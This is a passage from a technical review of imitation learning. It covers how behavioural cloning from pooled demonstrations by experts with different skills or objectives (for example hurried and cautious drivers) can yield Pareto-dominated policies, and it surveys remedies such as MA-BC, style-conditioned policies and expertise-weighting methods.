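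With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, replacing half of the Worse demonstrations with Better ones lowered the success rate from 52% to 47%. The interval for this difference is 1 to 9 percentage points. The effect did not appear with 24 demonstrations, where the half-and-half and all-Worse policies differed by only one success in total (246 and 245).

### Sampling by demonstration length

One possible explanation is that robomimic's default training procedure gives slow operators more weight. It draws short sequences uniformly from all the recorded steps, so a demonstration's influence is proportional to its length. In a Square dataset where the Worse pair recorded half of the demonstrations, they supplied 66% of the training sequences.

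Guo and colleagues tested this explanation by training another 576 Square policies with 12 seeds. Half used the default sampling procedure. For the other half, training picked a demonstration at random and then a sequence within it, so every demonstration counted equally. The excess at 25 seconds was 15% with the default and 14% with equal weighting, and both intervals excluded zero. The Worse pair's larger share of the training sequences therefore doesn't explain the excess.

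Giving every demonstration the same total weight moves an exact clone along the line towards the faster driver, as balancing the commuters' dataset by hours of driving does. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* points out that giving each behaviour the same weight can also be a poor choice in practice, because hard behaviours may need more training than easy ones.

### One operator, two or four

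Pooling lowered the odds of success even among experienced operators. With 40 demonstrations on Square and 12 seeds, the odds of success at 25 seconds were about 1.8 times as high (interval 1.2 to 2.7) for policies trained on a single Better operator as for policies trained on an equal mixture of the two Better operators. For the Worse pair, the estimate was 1.4, and its interval just included 1.

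Dataset size may explain why this result seems to conflict with the T-shirt experiment of Allshire and colleagues, in which pooling all operators appeared to help. Their pool was much larger than the single operator's dataset, while Guo and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations fixed. When Guo and colleagues instead doubled the size of a Better set by adding Worse demonstrations, success rose in all four cases they tested, so more data can outweigh the harm from pooling.

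Some pairs of one Better and one Worse operator needed about a third more demonstrations than predicted from the groups' average values, and one pair needed about a fifth fewer. Much of this variation arose because one Worse operator's demonstrations were far less useful than the other's. When Guo and colleagues used each operator's separate value instead, the interval for the difference from the prediction included zero for all four pairs. The pool of all four operators still needed about 15% more demonstrations than predicted, and its interval excluded zero.

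Results for a diffusion policy were less certain. Guo and colleagues trained it on sets of 24 and 100 Square demonstrations with eight seeds. It succeeded much more often than the mixture policy, and its estimated excess at 25 seconds was about 11%, but the interval ran from −9% to 35%. The mixture policy's interval also included zero in this smaller experiment, so the experiment cannot show whether diffusion reduces the harm from pooling.

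The cause of the excess is still uncertain. Guo and colleagues consider it consistent with earlier explanations based on differences in pace. A fast and a slow operator can take different actions in the same situation, which gives the network conflicting targets. These policies were also far from exact clones, since even the all-Better policies succeeded only 57% of the time, while every demonstration ends in success.

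These results show a loss from pooling, but not Pareto domination. The operators differed in skill and pace, and nobody asked them to pursue different objectives. The Worse pair's demonstrations were slower and produced less successful policies, so there was no trade-off between speed and success. Experts with conflicting objectives may also differ in pace and technique. If so, a policy cloned from a small pooled dataset could suffer this loss as well as the one that remains with unlimited data.

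## Experiments with experts who pursue different objectives

Testing whether a pooled clone is dominated requires knowing the rewards, which ordinary recorded demonstrations don't include. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulated environments whose designers chose the rewards and used programs as experts. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues ran the most direct test, in three environments small enough that they could calculate the whole Pareto front.

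### Three small worlds

| World | Task | Objectives | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Steer a submarine to one of several treasures, of which the more distant are worth more | Treasure value; −1 for every step | One minimises time, the other maximises treasure |
| Slippery Y-Maze | Walk up a stem to a fork, then left to a gem or right to gold; every move in the stem has a 10% chance of ending the run with nothing | Gold; gem | One always goes for gold, the other for the gem |
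| Resource Gathering | Collect gold and gems on a grid with roaming enemies | Gold; gems; −1 for meeting an enemy | One maximises gold, the other gems |

Each expert optimises only one objective. Each run starts in a cell chosen uniformly at random. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues trained one clone on both experts' data and a separate clone on each expert's data, and averaged the results over 100 trials.

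They measured how far each clone fell short of the front with a linear program. Let v₁, …, v_M be the return vectors at the corners of the front, and let Rᵢ be the range of objective i across those corners. The program chooses a mixture of corners, with non-negative weights βⱼ that sum to 1, and finds the largest δ for which

Σⱼ βⱼ vⱼ,ᵢ ≥ Jᵢ(π) + δ Rᵢ for every objective i.

δ is the gap from the earlier discussion of dominance, with each objective measured as a fraction of its range along the front so that the units don't matter. For the hurried and cautious drivers, both ranges are 11 and the gap is 4.5, so δ is about 0.41. If two experts are at opposite ends of a two-objective front and supply equal shares of the data, the clone is halfway along both ranges, so δ cannot exceed 0.5.

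In all three worlds, the pooled clone's distance from the Pareto front levelled off above zero as the dataset grew, while the separate clones' average distance fell towards zero. An algorithm that pools only part of the data also approached the front. The pooled clone therefore did not fail because it had too little data or because the worlds were too hard to learn.

In Resource Gathering, an expert who gives enemies no weight may run into one needlessly, and would then be dominated herself. The distance can't rule this out, because it can be zero even for a dominated policy.

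### One random choice or many

In Deep Sea Treasure, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues compared the pooled clone with the closest policy on the Pareto front. The clone randomised in every state where the experts disagreed, while the closest optimal policy randomised in a single state, where it chose between two adjacent treasures. They conclude that reaching points between the corners of the front requires some randomness, but that cloning does harm by spreading it across states.

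As in the example of the motorway and the school street, the damage comes from choices that value time differently, not from the number of random choices. An optimal policy can randomise only where the extra treasure is worth exactly the extra time, which in this world is usually in one state.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also describe the clone as randomising uniformly and its return as sagging deep into the interior of the polytope. With enough data, however, the clone's probabilities are equal only in states that both experts visit equally often. By the averaging result, its return then lies on the straight line between theirs, where it can still be far from the front.

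### Does the clone dither at the fork?

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for the Slippery Y-Maze. They write that both experts walk straight up the stem and separate only at the fork, and that pooling their data makes the clone hesitate there and repeatedly run the 10% risk. The averaging result can be used to check this explanation because it determines how often the clone visits the fork.

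Suppose first that every run started in the stem. The experts would then disagree only at the fork, and only the gold expert's data would cover the right branch, so a clone that turned right would continue to the gold. The clone would choose a branch only once. Both experts would also be optimal under equal weights for gold and gems, since each collects a prize as often as the risk allows. The pooled clone would therefore be Pareto-optimal.

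The random starts change this because half of the runs begin in a branch (the stem has 20 cells, including the fork, and each branch has 10). From the gem's branch, the gold expert walks back and crosses the fork, giving up a guaranteed gem for a 90% chance of gold, which is optimal only if the gem is worth at most 0.9 of the gold. From the gold's branch, the gem expert gives up guaranteed gold for a 90% chance of the gem, which is optimal only if the gold is worth at most 0.9 of the gem. No weights satisfy both conditions, so the pool must be dominated.

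The maze's published layout is enough to calculate the difference. The figures below assume unlimited data, with an equal share from each expert, and ignore the discount factor of 0.9999.

| Policy | Gold per run | Gems per run | Visits to the fork per run | Runs that end with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold expert | 0.673 | 0 | 0.47 | 32.7% |
| Gem expert | 0 | 0.673 | 0.47 | 32.7% |
| Pooled clone | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.47 | 32.7% |
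| Nearest exit, with a coin toss at the fork | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.22 | 30.2% |

The clone visits the fork as often as the experts do and fails no more often. The nearest-exit policy does better because it never crosses the fork between branches, whereas each expert crosses it in every run that starts in the wrong branch, which is a quarter of all runs. These 0.25 extra visits per run, each with a 10% risk of failure, reduce the prizes collected by 0.025 per run, or 0.0125 of each kind, which is the clone's entire shortfall.

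The clone does dither in a sense, because it sometimes turns round in a branch and comes back to the fork. In runs where it reaches the fork, it passes through 1.8 times on average. But it reaches the fork in only 26% of runs, compared with 47% for the experts, because when it starts in a branch it usually leaves by the nearer exit. These differences cancel, so the clone and the experts average about the same number of visits to the fork per run.

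The loss is about 0.019 of the range, far smaller than the drivers' 0.41. The dithering explanation would fit an equal-weight average of the two experts' policies much better, because that policy would wander at random in the branches, visit the fork 2.6 times per run and fall short by about 0.18. With little data, an ordinary clone could also make extra crossings by mistake, but those would disappear as the dataset grew.

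### Blended datasets in continuous control

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also used a simulated drone with continuous actions, but only to compare methods that train a separate policy for each expert. The earlier experiments of Kim and colleagues are more informative about pooling in continuous control. They generated expert demonstrations with a multi-objective reinforcement learning program trained on the true rewards, and kept two datasets, one for each of two preferences. They then mixed the datasets in proportions ranging from all of one to all of the other, and trained a new policy on each mixture. Every method received the same number of mixtures.

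Two of the methods were forms of behavioural cloning. One used a diffusion policy, and the other was the Behavior Transformer, which sorts actions into clusters and then predicts a cluster and a correction. Four more also acted in the simulator to try to match the experts' behaviour. All six learned from the blended data. The researchers compared these six with their own method, ParIRL, which infers reward functions from the demonstrations and uses them to train policies for new trade-offs. They also compared them with an "oracle", the full set of policies the expert program had found using the true rewards.

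The main score was hypervolume, which rates a set of policies. It is the volume of return vectors that, on every objective, are at least as good as a fixed reference point and no better than some policy in the set. With two objectives it is an area. If the reference point is (0, 0), a policy that earns (3, 1) covers an area of 3, and so does one that earns (1, 3). Their areas overlap by 1, so together they score 5. Adding a policy that earns (2, 2) raises the score to 6, while adding one that earns (1, 1) changes nothing.

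The hypervolumes that Kim and colleagues report are averages over three random seeds:

| World | Objectives | Diffusion cloning | Behavior Transformer | ParIRL, full method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Car | Speed, energy | 3.95 | 4.22 | 5.89 | 6.06 |
| MO-Swimmer | Speed, energy | 3.56 | 3.86 | 4.96 | 5.60 |
| MO-Cheetah | Speed, energy | 3.97 | 2.22 | 5.27 | 5.09 |
| MO-Ant | Speed, energy | 3.73 | 1.90 | 4.99 | 6.30 |
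| MO-AntXY | Speed along each of two axes | 3.76 | 1.54 | 5.61 | 6.78 |

On MO-Car, the two cloning methods scored 35% and 30% below the oracle, and the full method scored 3% below it. The oracle's score is only an estimate of the best possible score, since ParIRL beat it on MO-Cheetah.

Some shortfall in hypervolume is inevitable even with perfect cloning. The quarter-circle front from the earlier example, with the experts at its two ends, has a hypervolume of about 0.785. Exact clones of every mixture of the experts would fill the straight line between them and have a hypervolume of 0.5, which is 36% less. None of these clones dominates another, so they all contribute to the hypervolume, but each one except the two pure copies is dominated by some policy on the arc.

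MO-Car's rewards give a simple reason for such a bulge. The agent controls a car's acceleration a, between −1 and 1. At each step it earns 0.05 times its speed on one objective and 0.3 − 0.15a² for saving energy on the other. Suppose one expert accelerates at the maximum while the other coasts. A clone that picks between them at random at every step earns an average energy reward of 0.225 per step. Accelerating steadily at 0.5 earns 0.2625 and, if speed changes in proportion to acceleration, reaches the same speed on average. Blending the experts' actions would therefore have been better than choosing between them. Kim and colleagues note that their two cloning methods were built to handle several distinct actions and do not necessarily produce new ones.

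Hypervolume can't isolate this effect, because a set of clones also scores badly if they copy the experts poorly. The Behavior Transformer's 1.54 on MO-AntXY, less than a quarter of the oracle's score, looks more like a failure to imitate the experts than a faithful average of them. Kim and colleagues' plots of the returns are more direct evidence. For MO-AntXY, they show many of the diffusion clones in the low-performance region, away from the policies that ParIRL found.

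The same researchers tried ParIRL in CARLA, a driving simulator, with speed and energy consumption as the objectives. The experts were two versions of CARLA's rule-based driver with different maximum speeds. The "comfort" version drove slowly and stayed in its lane, while the "sport" version accelerated and changed lanes to overtake. From recordings of both, ParIRL produced agents whose driving fell between the two. Agents closer to the sport version drove faster and used more energy, and the number of lane changes rose from zero to two. One intermediate agent kept a moderate speed and changed lanes once. These agents illustrate compromises that cloning might miss, but the case study doesn't show that it does, because it gives no scores for policies cloned from the pooled demonstrations.

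### Data gathered under other preferences

Recordings from the wrong experts can do harm even when the learner knows the rewards and is told which trade-off to aim for. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that have a fixed dataset with rewards and cannot try anything out. Such a learner estimates how good each action is for its own weights, but the estimates are unreliable for actions outside the data. The usual remedy is to add a cloning term, so that the policy maximises

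Q(x, π(x)) − κ ‖π(x) − a‖²,

where Q is the estimated value, a is the recorded action and κ sets how strongly the policy must imitate the data. If the data come from people with other preferences, the second term pulls the policy towards what they did.

Lin and colleagues trained one policy solely for the first objective and another solely for the second, using recordings of simulated robots controlled by programs with many different preferences. When trained on the entire dataset, both policies did worse than the programs that had produced the data, and they earned nearly the same returns as each other despite their opposite goals. Performance gradually improved as the researchers restricted the data to recordings made under preferences closer to each policy's target.

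Reducing κ did not help, and sometimes made the value estimates diverge. Replacing the squared error with a latent-variable or diffusion model improved the results, and diffusion worked best. This suggests that part of the harm came from pulling the policy towards a mean action, not just from the conflict in preferences. The same problem appeared in both datasets, although only one of them included deliberately perturbed, suboptimal behaviour alongside the expert recordings.

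A low hypervolume for a policy cloned from a blended dataset does not by itself identify the cause, because cloning can lose hypervolume even when experts are not pooled anonymously. Lin and colleagues tested a clone that received the demonstrator's preference as an input, so it did not have to merge different preferences into one policy. On expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it reached a hypervolume of 5.60 million, close to the 5.79 million of the policies behind the data. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it reached only 2.12 million out of 5.21 million, a loss of more than half.

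### What human driving data can show

The experts in all of these experiments were programs. Most datasets of human driving styles are not well suited to extending the experiments to people, because they describe how people drive rather than how well they do on a set of objectives.

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *HAD-Gen*, sort recorded drivers into aggressive, normal and cautious ones using two measures of risk. Time headway is the distance to the car in front divided by one's own speed. Inverse time-to-collision is the closing speed divided by that distance. A driver travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres behind another car and closing the gap at 5 metres per second, has a headway of one second and would hit the other car in four seconds at these speeds. Drivers count as aggressive if they spend a large share of their time at high risk, whether or not they gain anything by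 it. A driver who follows too closely and arrives no earlier would get the same label as one who saves ten minutes, but only the second could be Pareto-optimal. Wang and colleagues separate the styles because learning one reward function from all drivers tends to produce an average driver, so their concern is lost variety rather than dominance.

*StyleDrive* likewise assigns its labels afterwards, from how the car moved. Bench2Drive-Speed, another dataset that *PersonaDrive* describes, has a rule-based driver travel at chosen target speeds, so its styles are not human preferences. *PersonaDrive*'s own recordings are better suited to the question, since the same 15 people drove the same routes under three instructions. The drivers' mean speeds cover one side of the trade-off, but checking whether the drivers were Pareto-optimal would also require scoring the same drives for risk.

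*PersonaDrive* includes something close to a pooled clone of human drivers. Its agent normally looks up two recorded examples in the chosen style at every step and uses them to plan. As a control, the researchers further trained the same base model, SimLingo, on all three styles together, along with some rule-based driving, but without the examples. They tested it on 220 simulated routes. The Driving Score combines route completion with penalties for infractions such as collisions, the success rate counts routes without any infraction, efficiency compares the car's speed with that of surrounding traffic, and comfort measures smoothness.

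| Agent | Driving Score | Success rate | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, before further training | 85.07 | 67.27% | 259.23 | 33.67 |
| Further training on pooled styles | 85.08 | 66.36% | 259.34 | 30.83 |
| *PersonaDrive*, neutral style | 87.55 | 69.50% | 264.83 | 31.20 |

The neutral agent beats the pooled model on all four measures, as one would expect if the pooled model were dominated. But the researchers evaluated the pooled model only once, and its deficit of 0.37 in comfort is small beside the spread of 5.72 reported for the base model. The neutral agent also has the retrieved examples to help it, and these raised the Driving Score to 88.95 even when they came from rule-based driving with no style. Its advantage may therefore have nothing to do with keeping the styles apart. A fairer test would give both agents the same help, score them on objectives the drivers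 actually traded off, and check that the drivers' own results lie on or near the Pareto front.

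## Keeping experts apart and pooling only where they agree

The most direct way to avoid the dominated policy that pooling can produce is to train a separate policy on each expert's recordings. With enough data, each policy copies a Pareto-optimal expert, so it is Pareto-optimal too. The difficulty is getting enough data from every expert, because each policy learns only from its own expert's recordings, even in situations where all the experts would act the same way.

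### One clone per expert

If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, her clone needs only one sample from that state to learn the action, but without one it has to guess. A state that makes up a fraction p of her visits is missing from N independent samples with probability (1−p)ᴺ, so it adds p(1−p)ᴺ to the expected share of visits in which the clone guesses. This is at most 1/(eN), where e ≈ 2.718. States she visits often are likely to appear in the data, and very rare states add little because she seldom reaches them, so the states that add the most are those she visits about once in N samples.

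If there are |X| states, the clone therefore guesses in at most |X|/(eN) of the visits on average. A discounted run contains 1/(1−γ) visits in total, and a wrong action can cost up to 1/(1−γ), the largest possible return. The expected loss on any objective is then at most

|X| / (e (1−γ)² N).

N has to grow in proportion to the number of states to keep this loss below a fixed level. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues point out that earlier results for single experts show that no method that uses only one expert's data can guarantee a better rate. With ten experts, each one's demonstrations would have to cover the whole problem on their own.

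### Sharing the undisputed states

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues propose an algorithm called Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC), which shares only part of the data. It takes one dataset per expert and has three steps:

1. Find every state that appears in at least two experts' datasets with different actions, and mark it as disputed.
2. Collect the samples from all the other states, whoever recorded them, into a common dataset.
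3. For each expert, train one policy by ordinary cloning on the common dataset together with all of her own data.

MA-BC trains each clone only on its own expert's data in states where the experts' demonstrations conflict, and on all the experts' data everywhere else. Suppose the hurried and the cautious driver both give way at roundabouts, but the hurried driver's recordings miss one roundabout. Her clone can learn what to do there from the cautious driver. Both drivers recorded the motorway and the school street, where their speeds differ, so MA-BC keeps those samples apart. An earlier compromise between pooling and separation included or excluded each expert's entire dataset, so with two experts it could only pool all the data or none of it.

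MA-BC returns one policy per expert, each meant to match that expert's trade-off. It therefore doesn't produce the policy that drives fast on the motorway and slowly past the school, even though the recordings show both behaviours. Someone also has to choose which policy to use.

### The Pareto path theorem

Sharing helps only if the experts agree in many states. The theorem behind MA-BC applies to neighbouring policies on the Pareto front. Two policies are neighbours if, for some weight vector, the set of best returns is exactly the line segment between their return vectors. If two deterministic neighbours differ in k states, a sequence of k + 1 deterministic Pareto-optimal policies leads from one to the other, changing the action in only one state at a time. In the proof, each change keeps the policy Pareto-optimal because both neighbours are optimal for the same weights.

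This extends Li and colleagues' result that neighbouring policies differ in a single state in almost all problems to structured problems where several policies share one return vector. Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine world from the previous section, is one such problem. When Sheebaelhamd and colleagues computed its front, nearly all the optimal policies differed from their neighbours in one state, but this did not hold at two corners.

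The theorem shows that the steps along the front can be small, but two experts may still be many steps apart. The hurried driver can become the cautious one in two steps, first by slowing down for the school and then by slowing down on the motorway. Each step changes one state and stays on the front, yet the two drivers disagree in both places. If two experts are 50 single-state changes apart, they disagree in at most 50 states, which is few in a problem with 1,000 states but could be all of them in a problem with 50. Sharing is therefore most promising between experts with similar priorities, and those at opposite ends of the front may have little to share.

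### How much data sharing saves

Let S be the number of states in which all experts take the same action and K the number in which they don't. Expert ℓ supplies N_ℓ of the N samples in total. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that no policy can beat her MA-BC clone's expected return by more than

ε_ℓ = [ C_ℓ S / N + K / N_ℓ ] / (e (1−γ)²)

on every objective. The first term covers the agreed states, where a sample from any expert is as good as one from her, so the error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. The second covers the disputed states, where only her own samples help. Both terms fall to zero as the data grow, whereas the pooled clone's loss can remain however much data it has.

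The coverage coefficient C_ℓ is the largest ratio, over all agreed states, of the share of her visits spent in that state to the share of all recorded samples that come from it. If all the experts visit each agreed state equally often, C_ℓ is 1. If she visits an agreed state that no other expert enters, C_ℓ takes its largest possible value, N/N_ℓ. The first term then becomes S/N_ℓ, and the bound is the same as for a separate clone.

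The table covers a problem with 1,000 states, 50 of them disputed, in which every expert supplies n samples. The bound in each case is some number divided by n, times a factor common to all cases. The last column gives the n needed to guarantee a loss of at most 1 when γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10.

| Training | Agreed states | Disputed states | Total | Samples per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
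| Separate clones | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 36,800 |
| MA-BC, two experts, identical coverage | 475 | 50 | 525 | 19,300 |
| MA-BC, two experts, the other visits each agreed state half as often | 633 | 50 | 683 | 25,100 |
| MA-BC, ten experts, identical coverage | 95 | 50 | 145 | 5,300 |

With more experts, the total would approach 50, because nobody else's data can help in the disputed states. But the example keeps K at 50 as experts join, whereas in practice each new expert may bring new disagreements. In MA-BC, a single dissenter makes a state disputed for everyone. If nine experts slow down at a crossing and the tenth doesn't, MA-BC can no longer pool the nine experts' data there.

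The bound is also pessimistic when coverage is uneven, because C_ℓ is the largest of the per-state ratios. One agreed state that only she visits raises the two-expert total from 525 to 1,000, the same as without sharing. If the proof kept each state's own ratio, that state would raise the total only to 525.5.

### The matching lower bound

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove that MA-BC is optimal in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. Their proof covers any method that receives two labelled datasets, cannot interact with the environment, and returns one policy for each expert. For every such method, they construct a two-objective problem in which its error is at least a constant times the two terms of the MA-BC bound, up to a cap for very small datasets.

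In the construction, the two experts take different actions at the start. Expert ℓ then enters a block of states common to both experts with probability p_ℓ, and otherwise a block that only she visits. Almost every state in a block has a right action that the algorithm can learn only from a demonstration. The right action earns a reward and leads to another random state in the same block, while a wrong one ends all future rewards. In a state missing from the data, the algorithm guesses wrong half the time. Because each right action leads to a new random state, the algorithm risks losing all future rewards at every step, so the loss grows with 1/(1−γ)² rather than 1/(1−γ).

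The coverage coefficient is C_ℓ = N p_ℓ / (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂). Suppose the datasets are equal in size, and the first expert enters the common block in 50% of runs and the second in 5%. The first expert's coefficient is then 1.82, close to its maximum of 2, so she gains almost nothing from sharing. The second expert's is 0.18, so her clone learns the common block mostly from the first expert's recordings. Sharing helps most when an expert has little data on a situation that others have recorded often. It doesn't help if the experts never both visit a state where they would agree, or if they disagree everywhere.

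This result depends on requiring one policy per expert. Without that requirement, an algorithm could learn one expert's policy well and return it for every expert. Every copy would be close to the Pareto front, and the other expert's data would be unnecessary.

### Measured gains and borrowed errors

In the three small worlds of the previous section, MA-BC approached the Pareto front with fewer samples than separate clones did. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues then varied how much the experts' recordings overlapped. In the lower-bound problem, they set the coverage coefficient directly, and MA-BC's lead grew as the coefficient fell. In Deep Sea Treasure and Resource Gathering, they changed how often a run began in a random place instead of a fixed one. More frequent random starts increased the overlap between the experts' paths and again widened MA-BC's lead. The main comparison used fully random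 starts, which favoured sharing. Robots that begin every demonstration from nearly the same position may gain less.

With very little data, MA-BC can borrow the wrong actions from another expert. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues trained it on only five trajectories from each of the two Deep Sea Treasure experts. In places the time-saving expert had not visited, its clone took much of its behaviour from the treasure-seeking expert. Most of the borrowed actions were useful, but in four places they steered the submarine away from the nearest treasure. With 50 trajectories per expert, the time-saving expert's demonstrations covered more of the sea and contradicted the borrowed actions in three of those four places, so MA-BC marked those states as disputed and used that expert's own actions there.

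These errors arise because MA-BC treats a state as agreed whenever the data contain no conflict, even if one expert never visited it. Suppose the cautious driver's recordings include no trip past the school. Her clone will copy the hurried driver and speed past it. One recorded trip of her own past the school would correct this. The error bound covers such cases because its second term counts every disputed state missing from her data as an error, whatever the clone does there. But the states an expert visits least are the last to be corrected, and some of them may be dangerous.

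The main theorem assumes that each expert always takes the same action in the same state. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues explain that an expert who randomises does not threaten Pareto-optimality, because all the actions she chooses between are optimal for her weights. But randomising may reduce how much data MA-BC pools. If two experts each choose between the same two actions with equal probability, their recordings will soon differ, and MA-BC will mark the state as disputed although they agree completely. People rarely repeat an action exactly, so with enough human data this strict rule would mark most states as disputed, and MA-BC would do little more than clone each expert separately.

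### Sharing between nearby states

In continuous problems, two recordings almost never contain exactly the same state. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues therefore adapt MA-BC to compare nearby states. Expert ℓ's clone may borrow another expert's sample (x′, a′) if her own data contain a sample (x, a) for which

‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ and ‖a − a′‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

The threshold δ is the maximum distance allowed between the states, and L is the highest rate at which her action changes between states. Suppose a driver's speed changes by at most 0.5 km/h per metre of road, and δ is 10 metres. Her clone can borrow a sample from 4 metres away if the speeds differ by at most 2 km/h, and one from 10 metres away if they differ by at most 5 km/h. A larger δ therefore brings in more data but also allows more disagreement.

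The original algorithm shares a sample unless the expert's own data contradict it, while the continuous version shares it only if one of her own nearby samples supports it. In regions she never visited, her clone therefore gets no samples from other experts, which keeps out wholly wrong actions but also useful ones.

The test used a simulated quadcopter. Its state is 12 numbers, including its angles, position and velocities, and its action sets the thrust and three turning forces. One expert put more weight on reaching the target position quickly, and the other put less weight on this to save energy. With very little data, a large δ greatly improved the clone of the energy-saving expert. With more data, small values gave the lowest error, and the best δ was smaller with a sample size of 100 than with 40. Any fixed δ leaves some error that more data do not remove, because the exact conflicts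 that would correct it almost never occur. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues call this version a heuristic and prove no guarantee for it. They also calculated L from the experts' true control rules, but an engineer with only recordings would have to estimate L.

### When nobody recorded who was driving

MA-BC requires each sample to be labeled with the expert who supplied it, but many pooled datasets lack such labels. Disputed states are still easy to find, because they appear with more than one action. Working out which disputed actions came from the same expert is harder. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues do this with a consistency graph. Each node is a disputed state paired with one of the actions recorded there, and an edge joins two nodes if a single trajectory contains both. The algorithm treats each connected group of nodes as one expert and trains a policy on that group together with the common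 data.

For the two drivers, the graph has four nodes: fast and slow on the motorway, and fast and slow past the school. The hurried driver's trips connect the two fast nodes and the cautious driver's trips connect the two slow ones, so the graph separates the drivers correctly.

If the data also include the driver who slows down only for the school, her trips join "fast on the motorway" to "slow past the school", which connects all four nodes. The algorithm then finds a single expert and trains one policy on the whole dataset, which is the pooled clone again. To rule this out, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues assume that no two experts take the same action in any disputed state. Two deterministic experts always satisfy this, but three can't if a disputed state offers only two actions. The two groups also merge if the hurried driver slows down for the school just once by mistake, and such a slip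 becomes more likely as the dataset grows.

The graph can also fall apart. To tie together one expert's actions in K disputed states, it is enough to observe a chain of K − 1 links between them. If each link has a probability of at least p of appearing in any one of N independent observations, the probability that some link is missing is at most

(K − 1)(1 − p)ᴺ.

With 50 disputed states and p = 1%, this limit is 32% for 500 observations and 0.2% for 1,000. But if the disputed states fall into two groups and no trajectory passes through both, p is zero and more data do not help. For example, a driver who uses the motorway only on weekdays and passes the school only on Saturdays would look like two different drivers.

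A more robust graph would use each trajectory's whole sequence of disputed actions as a node and join two trajectories if they overlap in some disputed state and conflict in none. A single slip would then no longer merge two experts directly. But finding the experts would require finding the graph's maximal cliques, which are groups where every node is joined to every other and no further node can be added, and no known method does this quickly for all large graphs. Learned representations face difficulties too. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) investigates whether unlabelled episodes reveal who acted. In one test with Ant, a simulated walking robot, very different body positions could accompany similar actions, so the visited states alone were a poor guide to identity.

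### One model with a style setting

If the labels exist, an engineer can also train a single network on all the data, with the expert's identity, preference or style as an extra input z. The policy is then π(a|x, z). With enough data, and a z that identifies each expert, setting z to one expert's value reproduces her policy. Like MA-BC, this method keeps conflicting actions apart and pools data on what the experts have in common. However, the network learns what to pool during training instead of following an explicit rule, and the method has no comparable guarantee.

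*PersonaDrive* separates driving styles in its data instead of its weights. The recordings from the 15 drivers fill three databases, one for conservative, one for neutral and one for aggressive driving, and a single network serves all three. To change style, the agent searches a different database, with no retraining. *PersonaDrive* reports that switching from the conservative to the aggressive style raised the agent's average speed by 19.8%.

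A style can also be a point on a scale. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, train a driving policy that takes a number for aggressiveness, which the user can set with a slider. The number comes from comparisons between pairs of recorded situations and actions. If V is the style value of each, the model gives the probability that the first is more aggressive as

e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂),

and training adjusts V to fit the comparisons. To avoid the cost of human judges, a scoring rule makes them. The score rises with speed and throttle and, if another vehicle is within 20 metres, also with closeness to it and with deviation from the lane line. A separate hidden code captures variation that has nothing to do with style, such as the steering needed to follow a roundabout. The slider therefore controls how aggressive the driving looks under this rule, which isn't the same as a trade-off between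 time and risk.

When rewards are available, the input can be a weight vector. Lin and colleagues train one network to serve all preferences, using fixed datasets with recorded rewards. They also estimate the preference behind each recording and leave out recordings whose preference is too far from the target. *PCHC* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one controller for a humanoid robot, which takes as input non-negative weights that sum to 1. This training can test trade-offs that nobody demonstrated and measure how well each one works.

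A conditioned clone gets no such feedback. If its data come only from the hurried driver and the cautious driver, they don't show what it should do at a setting halfway between the two. It might choose a medium speed in both places, which is dominated even when speed can vary smoothly.

Other systems infer the style from recent behaviour. In Hu, Chang and colleagues' *Making the World React Realistically* (2026), an encoder turns a simulated vehicle's recent motion into a style code and assigns it to one of three clusters. Each cluster has three small networks, and a router picks one to plan the vehicle's next movements. This makes traffic more varied and keeps each vehicle's style consistent. But recent motion also depends on road conditions, so an encoder may mistake a hurried driver in a traffic jam for a cautious one.

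*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) checks for this by putting models of different drivers in identical scenes. On two routes, the models' driving similarity scores with one another were 0.638 and 0.672, slightly below the 0.641 and 0.689 between the baseline and the personal trajectories. The models had therefore not all converged on one way of driving, but these differences are small.

Conditioning solves the problem of pooling only if someone chooses the style. Suppose instead that the system draws style z with probability q_z before each run and keeps it until the end. If each style copies one expert exactly, the average return is

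Σ q_z J(π_z).

Drawing a style at random once per run gives the experts' average. For the two drivers, an even draw amounts to tossing a coin before each trip, and the resulting averages are dominated, as the pooled clone's are. Redrawing the style at every step can be worse, because with even odds it produces the equal-weight average, which the pooled clone dominated in the two-room corridor.

### Mistaking values for errors

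Many methods for mixed datasets estimate how skilled each demonstrator is and give more weight to the better ones. This can work well when demonstrators differ in skill. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) tested one such method, ILEED, on robot tasks, grid worlds and chess endgames. ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7%.

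ILEED assumes that there is one optimal policy π* and that every demonstrator follows a noisy version of it. When there are finitely many actions, demonstrator i's policy in state x is

πᵢ(a|x) = ρᵢ(x) π*(a|x) + (1 − ρᵢ(x)) / |A|,

where |A| is the number of actions and ρᵢ(x) is her expertise, between 0 and 1. At 1 she acts optimally, and at 0 she picks an action at random. Expertise can vary from state to state, so one person can be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. Training chooses π* and all the expertise levels together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Beliaev and colleagues prove that this fits the data better than ordinary cloning unless all the demonstrators have identical policies, and they interpret the differences as differences in expertise.

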